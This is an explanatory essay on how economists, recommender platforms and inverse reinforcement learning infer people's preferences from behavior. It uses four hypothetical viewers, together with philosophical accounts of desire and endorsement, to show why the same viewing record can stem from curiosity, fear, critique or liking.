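# Telling curiosity, vigilance and endorsement apart when inferring preferences from behavior

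## Four reasons to watch the same video

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and companies that run online shops, video platforms and social media feeds infer them from clicks and viewing time. AI researchers have built methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, that infer the goals behind recorded behavior. Inference is difficult in all these cases because people do the same thing for different reasons, and the record of what they did usually omits the reason.

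Four people watch the same ten videos about one chemical plant. Some of the videos are tours of the site, some explain what it makes, and some argue about its safety. Ana wants to know how the plant works. Ben lives beside it and fears a leak. Chloe has noticed false claims in several of the videos and is collecting them for a rebuttal. Dev likes the plant and likes videos about it. All four watch on the same evening, in the same order, and finish every video. Nobody presses a like button, leaves a comment or searches for anything. The platform's log therefore holds four records that differ only in the account name.

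In practice, YouTube also draws on searches, channel subscriptions, the viewer's country and the time of day, and four real people would probably differ in at least one of these. But a viewer's country wouldn't show that Ben lives next door to the plant, and Chloe may take all her notes on paper.

The best eleventh item is different for each of them. Ana would benefit from a clear explanation of something the ten videos left unclear, such as how the operators keep a reaction from overheating, and then from a different subject. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, describe curiosity as a drive to close the gap between what a person knows and what they would like to know. Their measure of curiosity excludes anything the person has already consumed, on the grounds that information already absorbed leaves no gap to close. An eleventh tour that repeats the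 first ten would offer Ana little, even though a simple count of her views would rank chemical plants as her top interest.

Ben has little use for another video. He needs an alert when something changes, such as a leak, a fire or a permit to store more of a dangerous substance, and nothing on other days. Chloe needs inspection reports, emissions figures and the original source of a number that one of the videos misquotes. She collects false claims, so a new one might be worth her time, but she gains nothing from hearing an old one again. Dev wants more of the same, and he is the only one of the four who would be well served by a rule that recommends videos like the last ten.

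### Names for what the four are doing

All four give the videos their attention, which means looking, reading, lingering or opening, with no outward response. Engagement is broader and covers any behavior that a platform records as a response to an item, from watch time to likes, replies and shares. Because platforms record watch time, attention counts as engagement even if the viewer does nothing else. Ben, for example, is counted as engaged ten times, although he never reacted to a video.

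Ana watches out of curiosity, meaning she wants to know something for its own sake, whatever she thinks of it. Ben watches out of vigilance, meaning he attends to something because it might do harm and he may need to act. Vigilance is probably common in viewing data. Lerman (2026) explains in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that negative information draws more attention than positive information because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic. Chloe is preparing for critical engagement, which means reading, replying or sharing in order to examine, object or rebut, and watching the video is part of that work.

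Dev watches the video and endorses the plant. To endorse a want, an act or a thing is to approve of it on reflection. Philosophers disagree over what such approval consists in, but even with this rough definition, it matters which of these the person approves of. Ben does not endorse the plant, but he may fully endorse his own watching, because he thinks anyone living beside such a place ought to keep an eye on it. Chloe endorses her watching but rejects much of what she watches. Ana may have no view of the plant at all. The motives can also mix, and Ben may well grow curious about the plant while worrying about it.

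A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, while a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) makes a similar distinction between what users say they want and value and what their behavior suggests. Judging by the log, the four viewers have the same revealed preference, but they would each give a different answer if asked what they wanted to see next.

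### Why economists read wants off choices

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from the theory of consumer demand. The economists who founded that theory in the 1870s explained what people bought by the pleasure they expected from it, which they called utility, but nobody could observe that pleasure. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces the revisions that followed, each partly an attempt to bring the theory closer to something observable. In the 1930s economists gave up on amounts of pleasure and kept only rankings, though these too were in people's minds. A person could now prefer tea to coffee without preferring it by any particular amount.

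In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson extended the criticism to the rankings. He wrote in the journal *Economica* that economists did not claim to know by introspection how utility behaves, and that many people would deny that introspection could tell them how a consumer trades one good against another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed to "start anew" and define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The core rule of the resulting theory is that someone who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A, and to be consistent should then choose B only when A is unavailable. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains that Samuelson wanted to judge from people's purchases alone whether a change in prices had left them better or worse off.

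Such a theory doesn't need to identify motives, which is much of its appeal. An economist studying demand for bread need not know whether a shopper buys it out of hunger or to feed the ducks. Applied to the four viewers, the theory shows only that each preferred watching those videos that evening to the other available options. It doesn't show that each of them likes the plant or would welcome an eleventh video. Inferring from the choice that a viewer wants more such videos requires a further assumption about motive.

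If preference is just choice, the four viewers have the same preference, and a platform that knows what they chose can't be wrong about what they prefer. Most economists never went as far as Samuelson on this, and he may later have changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that now appears to prevail in economics and psychology is that a preference is a ranking in the mind. Choice is then evidence of preference, and it can be misleading evidence. Saying that a platform has misread Ben makes sense only on a view of this kind.

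### Why platforms do the same

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting engagement. The early systems of the 1990s worked largely from users' ratings. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe how research has since moved toward records of behavior. An entry in these records is typically a 1 if the person viewed or bought the item and blank otherwise, so it cannot show that someone watched a video and hated it. Castells and Jannach also caution that a purchase need not mean the buyer liked the item.

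Platforms came to rely on behavior because there is so much of it, rather than because they distrusted introspection. YouTube counts more than 80 billion signals a day, and viewers produce most of them just by using the site, whereas few people will fill out a survey after every video. YouTube also argues that a click is good evidence, because "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch". In 2012, after finding that people also clicked on videos with misleading titles, it added watch time as a second signal. TikTok (2023) describes finishing a longer video as a "strong indicator of interest", and each of the four viewers has finished ten.

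The software uses these signals to predict behavior. TikTok estimates how likely a person is to like, share, finish or skip a video and combines the estimates into a score. The company describes a higher score as "a closer match to your preferences". The social network X works similarly. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X published code in January 2026 that ranks posts by predicted engagement, using a model that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

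But predicting behavior is different from identifying preferences. *The Inversion Problem*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, takes its title from this difference. A recommender system predicts clicks, while the people who use it hope to identify preferences, and people can click mindlessly. What Ben watches differs from what he prefers, even though he is paying close attention. A forecast that he will finish an eleventh video about the plant is probably correct, so a platform that checked only whether its forecasts came true would miss the difference.

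The shortcut probably does little harm for much of what people watch. Someone who finishes ten football highlights very likely enjoys football. YouTube considers its signals well suited to music and entertainment but handles news and information differently, though its stated concern there is the quality of the information, not the viewer's motive. It also acknowledges that not all watch time is equal. It asks some viewers to rate what they watched, counts only videos rated four or five stars as time well spent, and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. A star rating might well distinguish Chloe from Dev, but it would help less with Ben, who could give five stars to a video that told him exactly what he was afraid of.

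### How a misreading feeds itself

Suppose a platform treats all four viewers as it would treat Dev. If this happened once, the result would be a wasted recommendation. But a system's recommendations help produce the data it later learns from. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides this cycle into three stages: the platform collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model's output goes back to the users and affects what they do next. Lerman describes the same loop, running from behavior through data and algorithm to exposure and back to behavior.

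In Ben's case, the model might infer a strong interest in the plant after he finishes ten videos about it. His feed then fills with videos about an accident at a similar site, a former worker's warnings, and a cloud over another town. He is uneasy scrolling past these because any of them might be relevant to his own street, so he watches them through. The log now contains twenty finished videos, and the model's estimate of his interest goes up. But the second ten don't favor "Ben likes this" over "Ben is afraid of this", because we would expect him to watch them either way. If the model can explain viewing only by liking, it will count every one of them as confirmation.

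Castells and Jannach warn that a system in such a loop can "get stuck in its own assumptions" and miss the value of choices it never observed. The platform has never observed what Ben would do if he had an alert he could trust. He might stop watching altogether, but the platform can't find out while it sends him only videos.

The mistake also spreads from one viewer to another. YouTube compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers and bases suggestions on the comparison. Ben's record resembles Dev's, so whatever Dev enjoys next may be suggested to Ben. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a similar toy example, comparing a movie recommender that learns from ratings of its own recommendations with one that recommends at random. The first wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes and makes their recommendations more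 alike, while the random one learns that their tastes differ. The first recommender goes wrong because it treats its data as a fair sample of what people like, when its own earlier guesses determined what they had the chance to respond to.

Chloe's feed goes wrong in a similar way. When she opens a dubious video to check it, the system counts that as a reason to show her another, and the video she is trying to rebut gains a view. Kim and colleagues write that algorithms treat such engagement "as endorsement and amplify similar content". One of their participants recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting an unwanted flood of them. This is one person's recollection, and a like is a stronger signal than any Chloe gave, but it is the kind of result to expect from a system that cannot distinguish interest in a claim from agreement with it.

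The error may well correct itself for Ana, because once she has her explanation she loses interest and stops finishing the videos, which gives the model a reason to show her something else. Ben will stay interested as long as the plant stands, and Chloe will as long as people keep making the claims. Their viewing will keep misleading the system, so the misreading is likely to last longest for these two, who are burdened with videos about what they fear or dispute.

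Ben could press "not interested", but some TikTok users complain that unwanted videos keep coming after they use such buttons, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). The button would also be wrong for Ben because he is intensely interested, and if it worked, it might hide the one video he needs, about a leak. A well-meaning platform could cause a similar problem if it took every finished video about a chemical plant as a sign of distress and removed the subject from people's feeds. Dev would lose something he enjoys, and Ben would lose his warning.

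## What it means to endorse what one wants or attends to

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates tells a story he has heard and believes about an Athenian named Leontius. Leontius was walking up from the port of Piraeus when he noticed dead bodies at the place of public execution. He longed to look at them, but the thought also disgusted him. For a while he resisted and covered his head. Then the longing overcame him, and he ran up to the corpses with staring eyes and cried to those eyes, "There, ye wretches, take your fill of the fine spectacle!"

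In Plato's Republic, Socrates uses the story of Leontius to argue that the soul has parts. He holds that a single thing cannot act in opposite ways toward the same object, at the same time and with the same part of itself. Some people are thirsty and still refuse to drink, so whatever holds them back must differ from whatever drives them to drink. Socrates calls the restraining part reason and the driving part appetite. He then cites Leontius, who is furious with his own desire to look at corpses, as evidence that anger also differs from appetite. The case is instructive even if one doubts that souls have parts, because Leontius acts on his strongest desire, and knows he has it, while opposing it.

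### Approving of the looking and approving of the corpses

Leontius approved neither of looking nor of what he was looking at, so the two are easy to confuse in his case. The four viewers of the chemical plant videos show how the two judgments can differ.

| Who is looking | Do they approve of the looking? | Do they approve of what they look at? |
|---|---|---|
| Leontius | No | No, the corpses disgust him |
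| Ana (curious) | She may never have considered it | She has no view of the plant |
| Ben (afraid of a leak) | Yes | No, he fears the plant |
| Chloe (preparing a rebuttal) | Yes | No, she disputes the claims |
| Dev (a fan) | Probably | Yes, he likes the plant |

Ben and Leontius have the same opinion of what they look at but differ on whether they approve of looking at it. Nobody in the table admires a thing while disapproving of the time they spend on it, but Dev would if he had promised himself an early night. Ana's "no view" is different from both yes and no, and it probably describes a good deal of everyday watching.

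A record of where Leontius looked would resemble the record of an enthusiast. A bystander who saw him cover his head and heard him curse could have told them apart. Exactly what the bystander would have known about Leontius depends on what it is to want something, and on what a person adds to a want by approving of it.

### Wanting as readiness to act

The simplest theory of desire, and the most widely held according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that wanting something is being disposed to act to get it. A person who wants a mango is disposed to get one, though she may crave it and still be unwilling to go to the shop. But not every disposition to act is a desire, since a woman who tends to stutter does not thereby want to stutter. In the usual version of the theory, therefore, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take whatever actions one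 believes are likely to make it so.

The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the theory that wanting something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault and so lose the point. The belief makes her nervous, and her nerves dispose her to serve in exactly that way. She now meets the theory's condition for wanting a double fault, though she plainly dreads one. Some defenders reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action, as a heart's function is to pump blood, and that a belief about double faults has no such function. The reply seems to work, but a spectator watching the serve can't see this difference between wanting and dreading.

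The theory may also leave out too much. A person can want a committee to decide in their favor regardless of what they themselves do, so nothing they do could help satisfy that want. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) uses wants of this kind to make the objection, and adds that they can be serious when they spring from concern for other people. Ben has such a want. He wants there to be no leak, for his family's sake as much as his own, but he can't do anything to prevent one. His watching might only help him escape it. A defender of the theory could call this a wish and reserve the word "desire" for things a person can help bring about, but the log would still omit what Ben cares about most.

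Feelings may be a better guide. According to a rival theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it doesn't. This correctly implies that Ben wants the tanks to be sound, since he is relieved by every sign that they are and alarmed by every sign that they aren't. Critics object that people are pleased because they got what they wanted, and that a cause must be distinct from its effect. Even if they are right, pleasure and displeasure would still be good evidence of desire, but the fact that someone finished a video doesn't show whether they felt either.

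### Attention in a favorable light

Neither theory gives attention a central place, but the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon does in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel 2002) quotes his view that a person has a desire "in the directed-attention sense" for something if the thought of it keeps occurring to them "in a favorable light". By this he means that the person's attention turns insistently toward considerations that seem to count in favor of the thing. His example is a man who keeps looking eagerly at computer advertisements and takes the features of the new models as reasons to own one.

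Scanlon draws on Warren Quinn's case of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or even to avoid silence. He sees nothing good about the radios being on. Scanlon concludes that such an urge lacks something ordinary desires have.

Worry fails Scanlon's test because the thing worried about does not appear in a favorable light. The thought of a leak recurs to Ben at least as insistently as the thought of a computer recurs to the man with the newspaper, but nothing seems to Ben to count in favor of a leak. Checking does seem to him worth doing, so in Scanlon's sense he wants to check but does not want a leak.

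Leontius is a harder case because Plato doesn't tell us whether the corpses had any appeal for him. Scanlon allows that something can seem to be a reason to a person who judges that it isn't one, as when an ex-smoker sees the appeal of a cigarette but believes there is no good reason to have it. If the corpses appealed to Leontius in this way, he desired to look at them in the directed-attention sense. Otherwise, he was closer to the man with the radios.

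Copp and Sobel argue that the test is both too broad and too narrow. The man with the newspaper might describe himself as having a compulsive preoccupation, in which he keeps seeing reasons to buy a computer but has no desire for one and wishes the thoughts would stop. And a baby can want its mother to pick it up, as a cat can want things, without any concept of a reason. These are good objections to a definition of desire. They weaken the narrower point about Ben less, because they don't suggest that a thought which recurs only in an unfavorable light is a desire for its object.

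They also point out that philosophers in the tradition of David Hume often use "desire" broadly, to cover hopes, fears and all other attitudes for or against something, as long as the attitudes themselves are neither true nor false. In that sense, Ben's fear of a leak is a desire. An observer who says that Ben has a strong "desire" concerning leaks may therefore have established only that he cares about them, not whether he is for or against them.

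A football example raises a further puzzle for Scanlon's account. Katie wants Ohio State to win a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that her desire draws her attention not only to reasons for wanting the win, but also to news of the game, chances of getting more news, and people discussing it. These effects seem just as much a part of wanting. A supporter of the other team, who dreads an Ohio State win, would follow much of the same news, as would a neutral who merely wonders how the game will end.

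### Wanting to know whether

Someone who is curious about an outcome but neutral about which way it goes still has a desire. Wanting to find out what happened to an old friend is as familiar as wanting a drink of water, though philosophers disagree about whether the two are fundamentally the same state of mind. Curiosity differs from other desires because it is a desire to know whether something is so, rather than for it to be so.

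Let *p* stand for "the reactor can overheat". Someone who wants *p* to be true gets what they want only if it is true. Someone who wants to know whether *p* can get what they want in two ways: *p* is true and they know it, or *p* is false and they know that. If K*p* means that the person knows that *p*, then

- the desire that *p* is satisfied when *p*;
- the desire to know whether *p* is satisfied when K*p* or K(not-*p*).

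Neither condition follows from the other. The reactor may be able to overheat without Ana ever learning of it, which would satisfy a saboteur but not her curiosity. Or she may learn that it can't overheat, which would satisfy her curiosity but disappoint the saboteur. So the effort people put into finding something out is not, on its own, evidence of which answer they hope for.

Ben wants to know whether there is a leak, so his desire has the same form as Ana's. But he wants to know because he wants there to be no leak, and wants to get away if there is one. He therefore prefers one answer to the other. If he learns there is no leak, he can sleep, but if he learns there is one, he will go to the car. Ana would be satisfied with either answer. Many people are in both positions at once, such as a patient who is fascinated by the disease she may have.

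Leontius doesn't quite fit this pattern, since he already knew the bodies were there and doesn't seem to have been troubled by any question about them. He wanted to see them. Some curiosity does seem to be a wish to know what a thing looks like or how it feels, which no description will satisfy. Someone can have even this wish while loathing the thing.

### Wanting to want

Leontius wanted to look, and he also had an attitude toward that desire. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such attitudes in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. When people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them, he says they have a second-order volition.

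A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. For Frankfurt, what counts is a second-order volition, which is wanting that desire to be effective, so that it moves one to act. He illustrates the difference with a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics and believes he could help them more if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. The physician wants to have the craving, but he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may even arrange things beforehand so that he couldn't take it if the craving came. In Watson's retelling, the man is simply curious to know what addiction is like. So wanting to want something doesn't show that one approves of it.

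Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose craving has the same bodily cause and the same irresistible force. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He has a desire to take the drug and a desire to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The second has both desires and doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, his term for a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. All three take the drug, so a chart of their doses would not distinguish them.

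During his walk, Leontius was what Frankfurt calls an unwilling addict, moved by a desire he did not want to be moved by. Ben is moved by a concern for safety, and he wants that concern to move him. Ana may be a wanton about these videos, meaning that she neither wants nor objects to being moved by her desire to watch them. The term is not a criticism, since Frankfurt grants that adults act on some desires without having any volition about them. If he is right, a questionnaire that requires everyone to say whether they approve of their viewing will lead some people to report an attitude they did not have.

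A second-order volition need not involve approval on reflection. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. He counts these volitions as evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

### Valuing and merely desiring

Why should a desire count as what the person endorses just because it is about another desire? Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about second-order desires too. Suppose Leontius wants to look, wants not to be moved by that want, and doesn't care which of the two prevails. His second-order desire is then just another competing desire. If it needs a third-order desire to give it authority, the third will need a fourth, and so on.

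Frankfurt saw that desires about desires could continue to ever higher orders. He answered that a person can identify with a desire "decisively", and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary. He argued that either Frankfurt is simply refusing to consider further orders, or the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, explains endorsement.

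*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) reconstructs Frankfurt's attempt, in later writings, to show that a person can stop evaluating their desires without being arbitrary. Someone checking a sum can stop without being arbitrary once they accept the result without reservation, believing that further accurate checks would only confirm it. A person might decide on a desire in the same way. But people can be unhappy with their decisions, so Frankfurt moved from decision to satisfaction, which means having no interest in changing the endorsing desire. Rostbøll replies that this description comes very close to Frankfurt's own wanton, who also has no interest in changing anything. We would also have to ask how the person came to be satisfied. The objection is strong because contentment can come from reflection or from never having reflected.

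Watson proposed starting from values instead. In his view, to value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and thinking it good itself brings some motivation. Other desires arise regardless of whether the person thinks their objects are good. For example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent's face with the racquet. He puts no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. An observer who assigned every outcome just enough value to explain the player's urges would therefore misdescribe his values.

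People can differ in what they value without differing in what they want. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they need nourishment or because eating is pleasant, but they want the same thing each time. For Watson, the difference lies in where a want comes from and how it fits with the person's other ends. He takes people's values to be the principles and ends that they would, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, present as part of a good and defensible life. Ben's desire to look came from such values, while Leontius's did not.

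Watson concedes that valuing is hard to distinguish from merely desiring in behavioral terms, since people are disposed to pursue both what they value and what they merely desire. Behavior is still some evidence, because we would doubt that someone held a value that never inclined them to act. Even this check has exceptions. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tired or despairing people may see all the good there is to be done and lack the will to do it. If Chloe gives up on her rebuttal in despair, she may value the truth as much as ever.

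Upbringing makes endorsement harder to identify. A man raised to think that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it even after he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson treats this aversion as a mere desire, though the man may express it in moral language. But his upbringing may have shaped his cool judgment too. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises brainwashing as a problem for Frankfurt, and admits in a footnote that it applies equally to his own essay. The later discussion of impulsive use covers whether a cool moment deserves such authority at all.

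### What people would want under better conditions

In *Dispositional theories of value*, his contribution to the same 1989 symposium, David Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. His example is an addict who desires a drugged daze but wants to be rid of that desire. The addict has no desire for ordinary sobriety but wishes he had, so he values sobriety.

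Frankfurt's physician is an awkward case for Lewis's account, because he desires to desire the drug and surely doesn't value taking it. Lewis's defenders could exclude him by restricting the formula to desires that a person wants to have for their own sake, since the physician wants his craving only as a means. The merely curious man is harder to exclude. Lewis himself worried about how his theory ties values to our psychology. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his label for it, "subjectivism with bells and whistles". He denied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but conceded that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it.

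Informed-preference accounts drop the desire to desire and rely only on what a person would want under better conditions. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This test could separate good wants from bad ones without anyone having to consult a higher self. Ben's desire to watch would survive learning that the tanks are old, but probably not learning that the company had emptied them.

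The crudest version, on which we ask what Ana would want to watch if she knew everything about the plant, fails for curiosity. She would want to watch nothing, because she would have nothing left to find out, but that doesn't mean her curiosity was mistaken. Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Facts and Values* (1986) by asking what a fully informed Ana would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The informed Ana might well recommend the video on cooling systems.

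Critics doubt that there is any such adviser. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that we would have to know what each of the lives open to us is like to live in order to compare them, and that living some of them could leave a person unable to appreciate others. Vivid information also may not improve a desire. Allan Gibbard noted in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that dwelling on the digestive processes of one's fellow diners could spoil the wish to eat in company, but this hardly shows that the wish is irrational. These accounts are probably most useful for small questions, where a person lacks one fact and we can guess what difference it would make.

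### The case for staying with behavior

All these accounts appeal to something that an observer can't see, and they disagree about what it is. This makes Samuelson's wish to avoid unobservable concepts look more reasonable. Self-reports don't fully solve this problem, because people can deceive themselves about their values, and Frankfurt's wanton has no higher-order volitions to report.

Amartya Sen gave the classic reply in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that economists are interested in choices because they assume choices reveal underlying preferences, so revealed preference theory never really did away with the mind. That assumption can be wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both keep silent because they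 accept a moral rule against informing, someone inferring their preferences from their choices would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, when each may care only about his own. Sen thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of asking people about their preferences and underestimated the difficulty of inferring them from behavior.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about what the chooser believed. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Life with her was available, but it would be absurd to infer that he preferred death to it. Hausman takes a preference to be a comparative evaluation that counts everything the person thinks relevant.

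Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) accepts the point about belief but denies that it refutes the theory. Thoma argues that economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them. Romeo saw his options as death and life without Juliet, and his choice does reveal a preference between those. Describing options this way requires a limited amount of psychology, but preference itself can remain a pattern in choice, and economists need not say what produces the pattern.

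Thoma's defense probably succeeds for economists who only want to model choices. It also allows the four viewers to have different revealed preferences. Ben chose to watch a video that might warn him rather than spend the evening uninformed, and Dev chose a video about something he likes rather than one about something else. But we can describe their options this way only if we already know that Ben believes a leak could reach his street, and the log doesn't record beliefs.

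## Why behavior alone does not fix the motive

To infer Ben's preferences from the log, an observer has to make assumptions about how he makes decisions as well as what he believes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) state these assumptions mathematically, so we can see exactly where an inference about Ben goes wrong.

### From rewards to behavior and back

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how desirable it is to the agent. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with recorded behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it.

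The first step is to describe the situation. A state for Ben might be "has seen three videos, and a fourth is on offer", and his actions might be to watch it or close the app. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. A discount factor, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The expected utility of an action *a*, written EU(*a*), is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterward.

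The second step is to choose a decision model, meaning the assumed process that turns a person's wants and beliefs into behavior. The usual choice is noisy rationality, on which people tend to take the better option but sometimes don't:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(α · EU(*a*))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we work out the right-hand side for every action and scale the results to add up to 1. The number α sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always picking the best action. If watching has an expected utility of 1 and closing the app has 0, a person with α = 1 watches with probability 0.73, and a person with α = 3 watches with probability 0.95.

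Economists use the same formula but usually attribute the noise to definite reasons that the observer can't see, while IRL researchers treat the behavior itself as partly random, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. The economists' interpretation fits the four viewers better, since none of them is watching at random.

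The third step is to run the model backward with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose a viewer either likes the videos, is afraid of a leak, or doesn't care, and we start with equal confidence in each hypothesis. Liking gives watching an expected utility of 1. Fear also gives it 1, because a warning would be worth so much, and indifference gives it 0. With α = 1, the probability of finishing all ten videos is about 0.044 under liking, 0.044 under fear and 0.001 under indifference. After ten videos we should therefore put about 49 percent on liking, 49 percent on fear and 1 percent on indifference. The viewer very probably has some reason to watch, but we still can't tell whether it is liking or fear.

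### Many rewards for one behavior

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they identified this problem and called it degeneracy. For any observed behavior, a large set of reward functions would make it optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the person did was optimal. Any other constant reward also works, as long as the person's actions can't change the length of the evening.

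Assuming that people are noisily rational rules out the constant reward, because people with nothing to gain would choose at random and would be unlikely to finish ten videos in a row. But it leaves a subtler ambiguity, which matters more for Ben. Suppose he watches a video, learns there is no leak tonight and goes to bed reassured. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions for his evening.

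| What Ben does | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the video | 0 | 9 |
| Then goes to bed reassured | 10 | 0 |
| Closes the app without watching | 0 | 0 |

In the first explanation, watching is a chore he does to get a good night's sleep. In the second, he enjoys watching and gets nothing from the reassurance. The plan to watch is worth 9 in both (0 + 0.9 × 10 and 9 + 0.9 × 0), so they predict the same behavior with the same probability.

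There is a general recipe for making such pairs. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number *h*(*s*), add the discounted number of the state the person moves into, and subtract the number of the state they leave:

new reward = old reward + 0.9 × *h*(next state) − *h*(current state)

In Ben's case *h* is 10 for being reassured and 0 otherwise. Over a whole evening the additions and subtractions cancel, so the person's choices don't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, if people are noisily rational and we know the transition rule and discount factor, behavior determines the reward function except for changes of this kind. Such a change can move value from the result of an act to the act itself, which is the difference between Ben and Dev.

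The two functions make different predictions when circumstances change. If the platform started showing Ben only old videos, from which he could learn nothing about tonight, he would lose his reason to watch under the first function but keep watching under the second. A platform that has inferred the wrong function can therefore predict his viewing perfectly until it changes the feed.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a perfect fit, in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This model reproduces the behavior exactly, whatever the person's real rewards are. It also implies that people most want whatever they do most often. A platform assumes something close to this when it ranks videos by predicted engagement.

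Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit the observed behavior, one that makes that behavior better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives a definite answer, which may be a good one for a robot that has to copy a skilled driver. For Ben, it would favor a reward that makes watching far better than stopping, and we have no particular reason to think that is his actual reward.

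### When the decision model is also unknown

So far we have assumed that people are noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if we don't know how rational a person is. They call the decision model a planner, a function that maps a reward function to behavior. The observer then has to infer both the planner and the reward from the behavior they jointly produce.

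Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behavior. This is because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior can be paired with any reward. Three of the pairs they construct correspond to familiar explanations of why someone finishes ten videos. In each, closing the app has a reward of 0.

| Story | Reward for watching | Planner | Prediction | What would help the viewer |
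|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching is liked | +1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Finishes all ten | More videos |
| Watching is compulsive and disliked | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Finishes all ten | Help with stopping |
| Watching is an indifferent habit | 0 | Watches whatever the reward | Finishes all ten | Nothing in particular |

Adding noise to the model of choice doesn't identify the motive. In the formula for noisy rationality, a reward of −1 with α = −1 gives the same product as a reward of 1 with α = 1, so a viewer with either pair of values watches each video with probability 0.73.

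Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second planner, even though it seems absurd that someone would always take the worst option, including the lunch they hated most. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behavior can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. But we can build each of the three pairs in the table by adding a few lines of code to the shortest description of the behavior, so all three are among the simplest pairs that fit.

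Finding the sensible pair of planner and reward function would not help either. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the new pair produces the same behavior with only a slightly longer program, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they actually want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones. A believable compulsive viewer dislikes watching and can't stop once the phone is in hand, but still chooses lunch well, and each such detail makes the program longer. Their own example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of each effect. The conjecture seems likely to be true, although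 the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language with a one-letter name for the sensible pair, but only by already knowing which pair is sensible.

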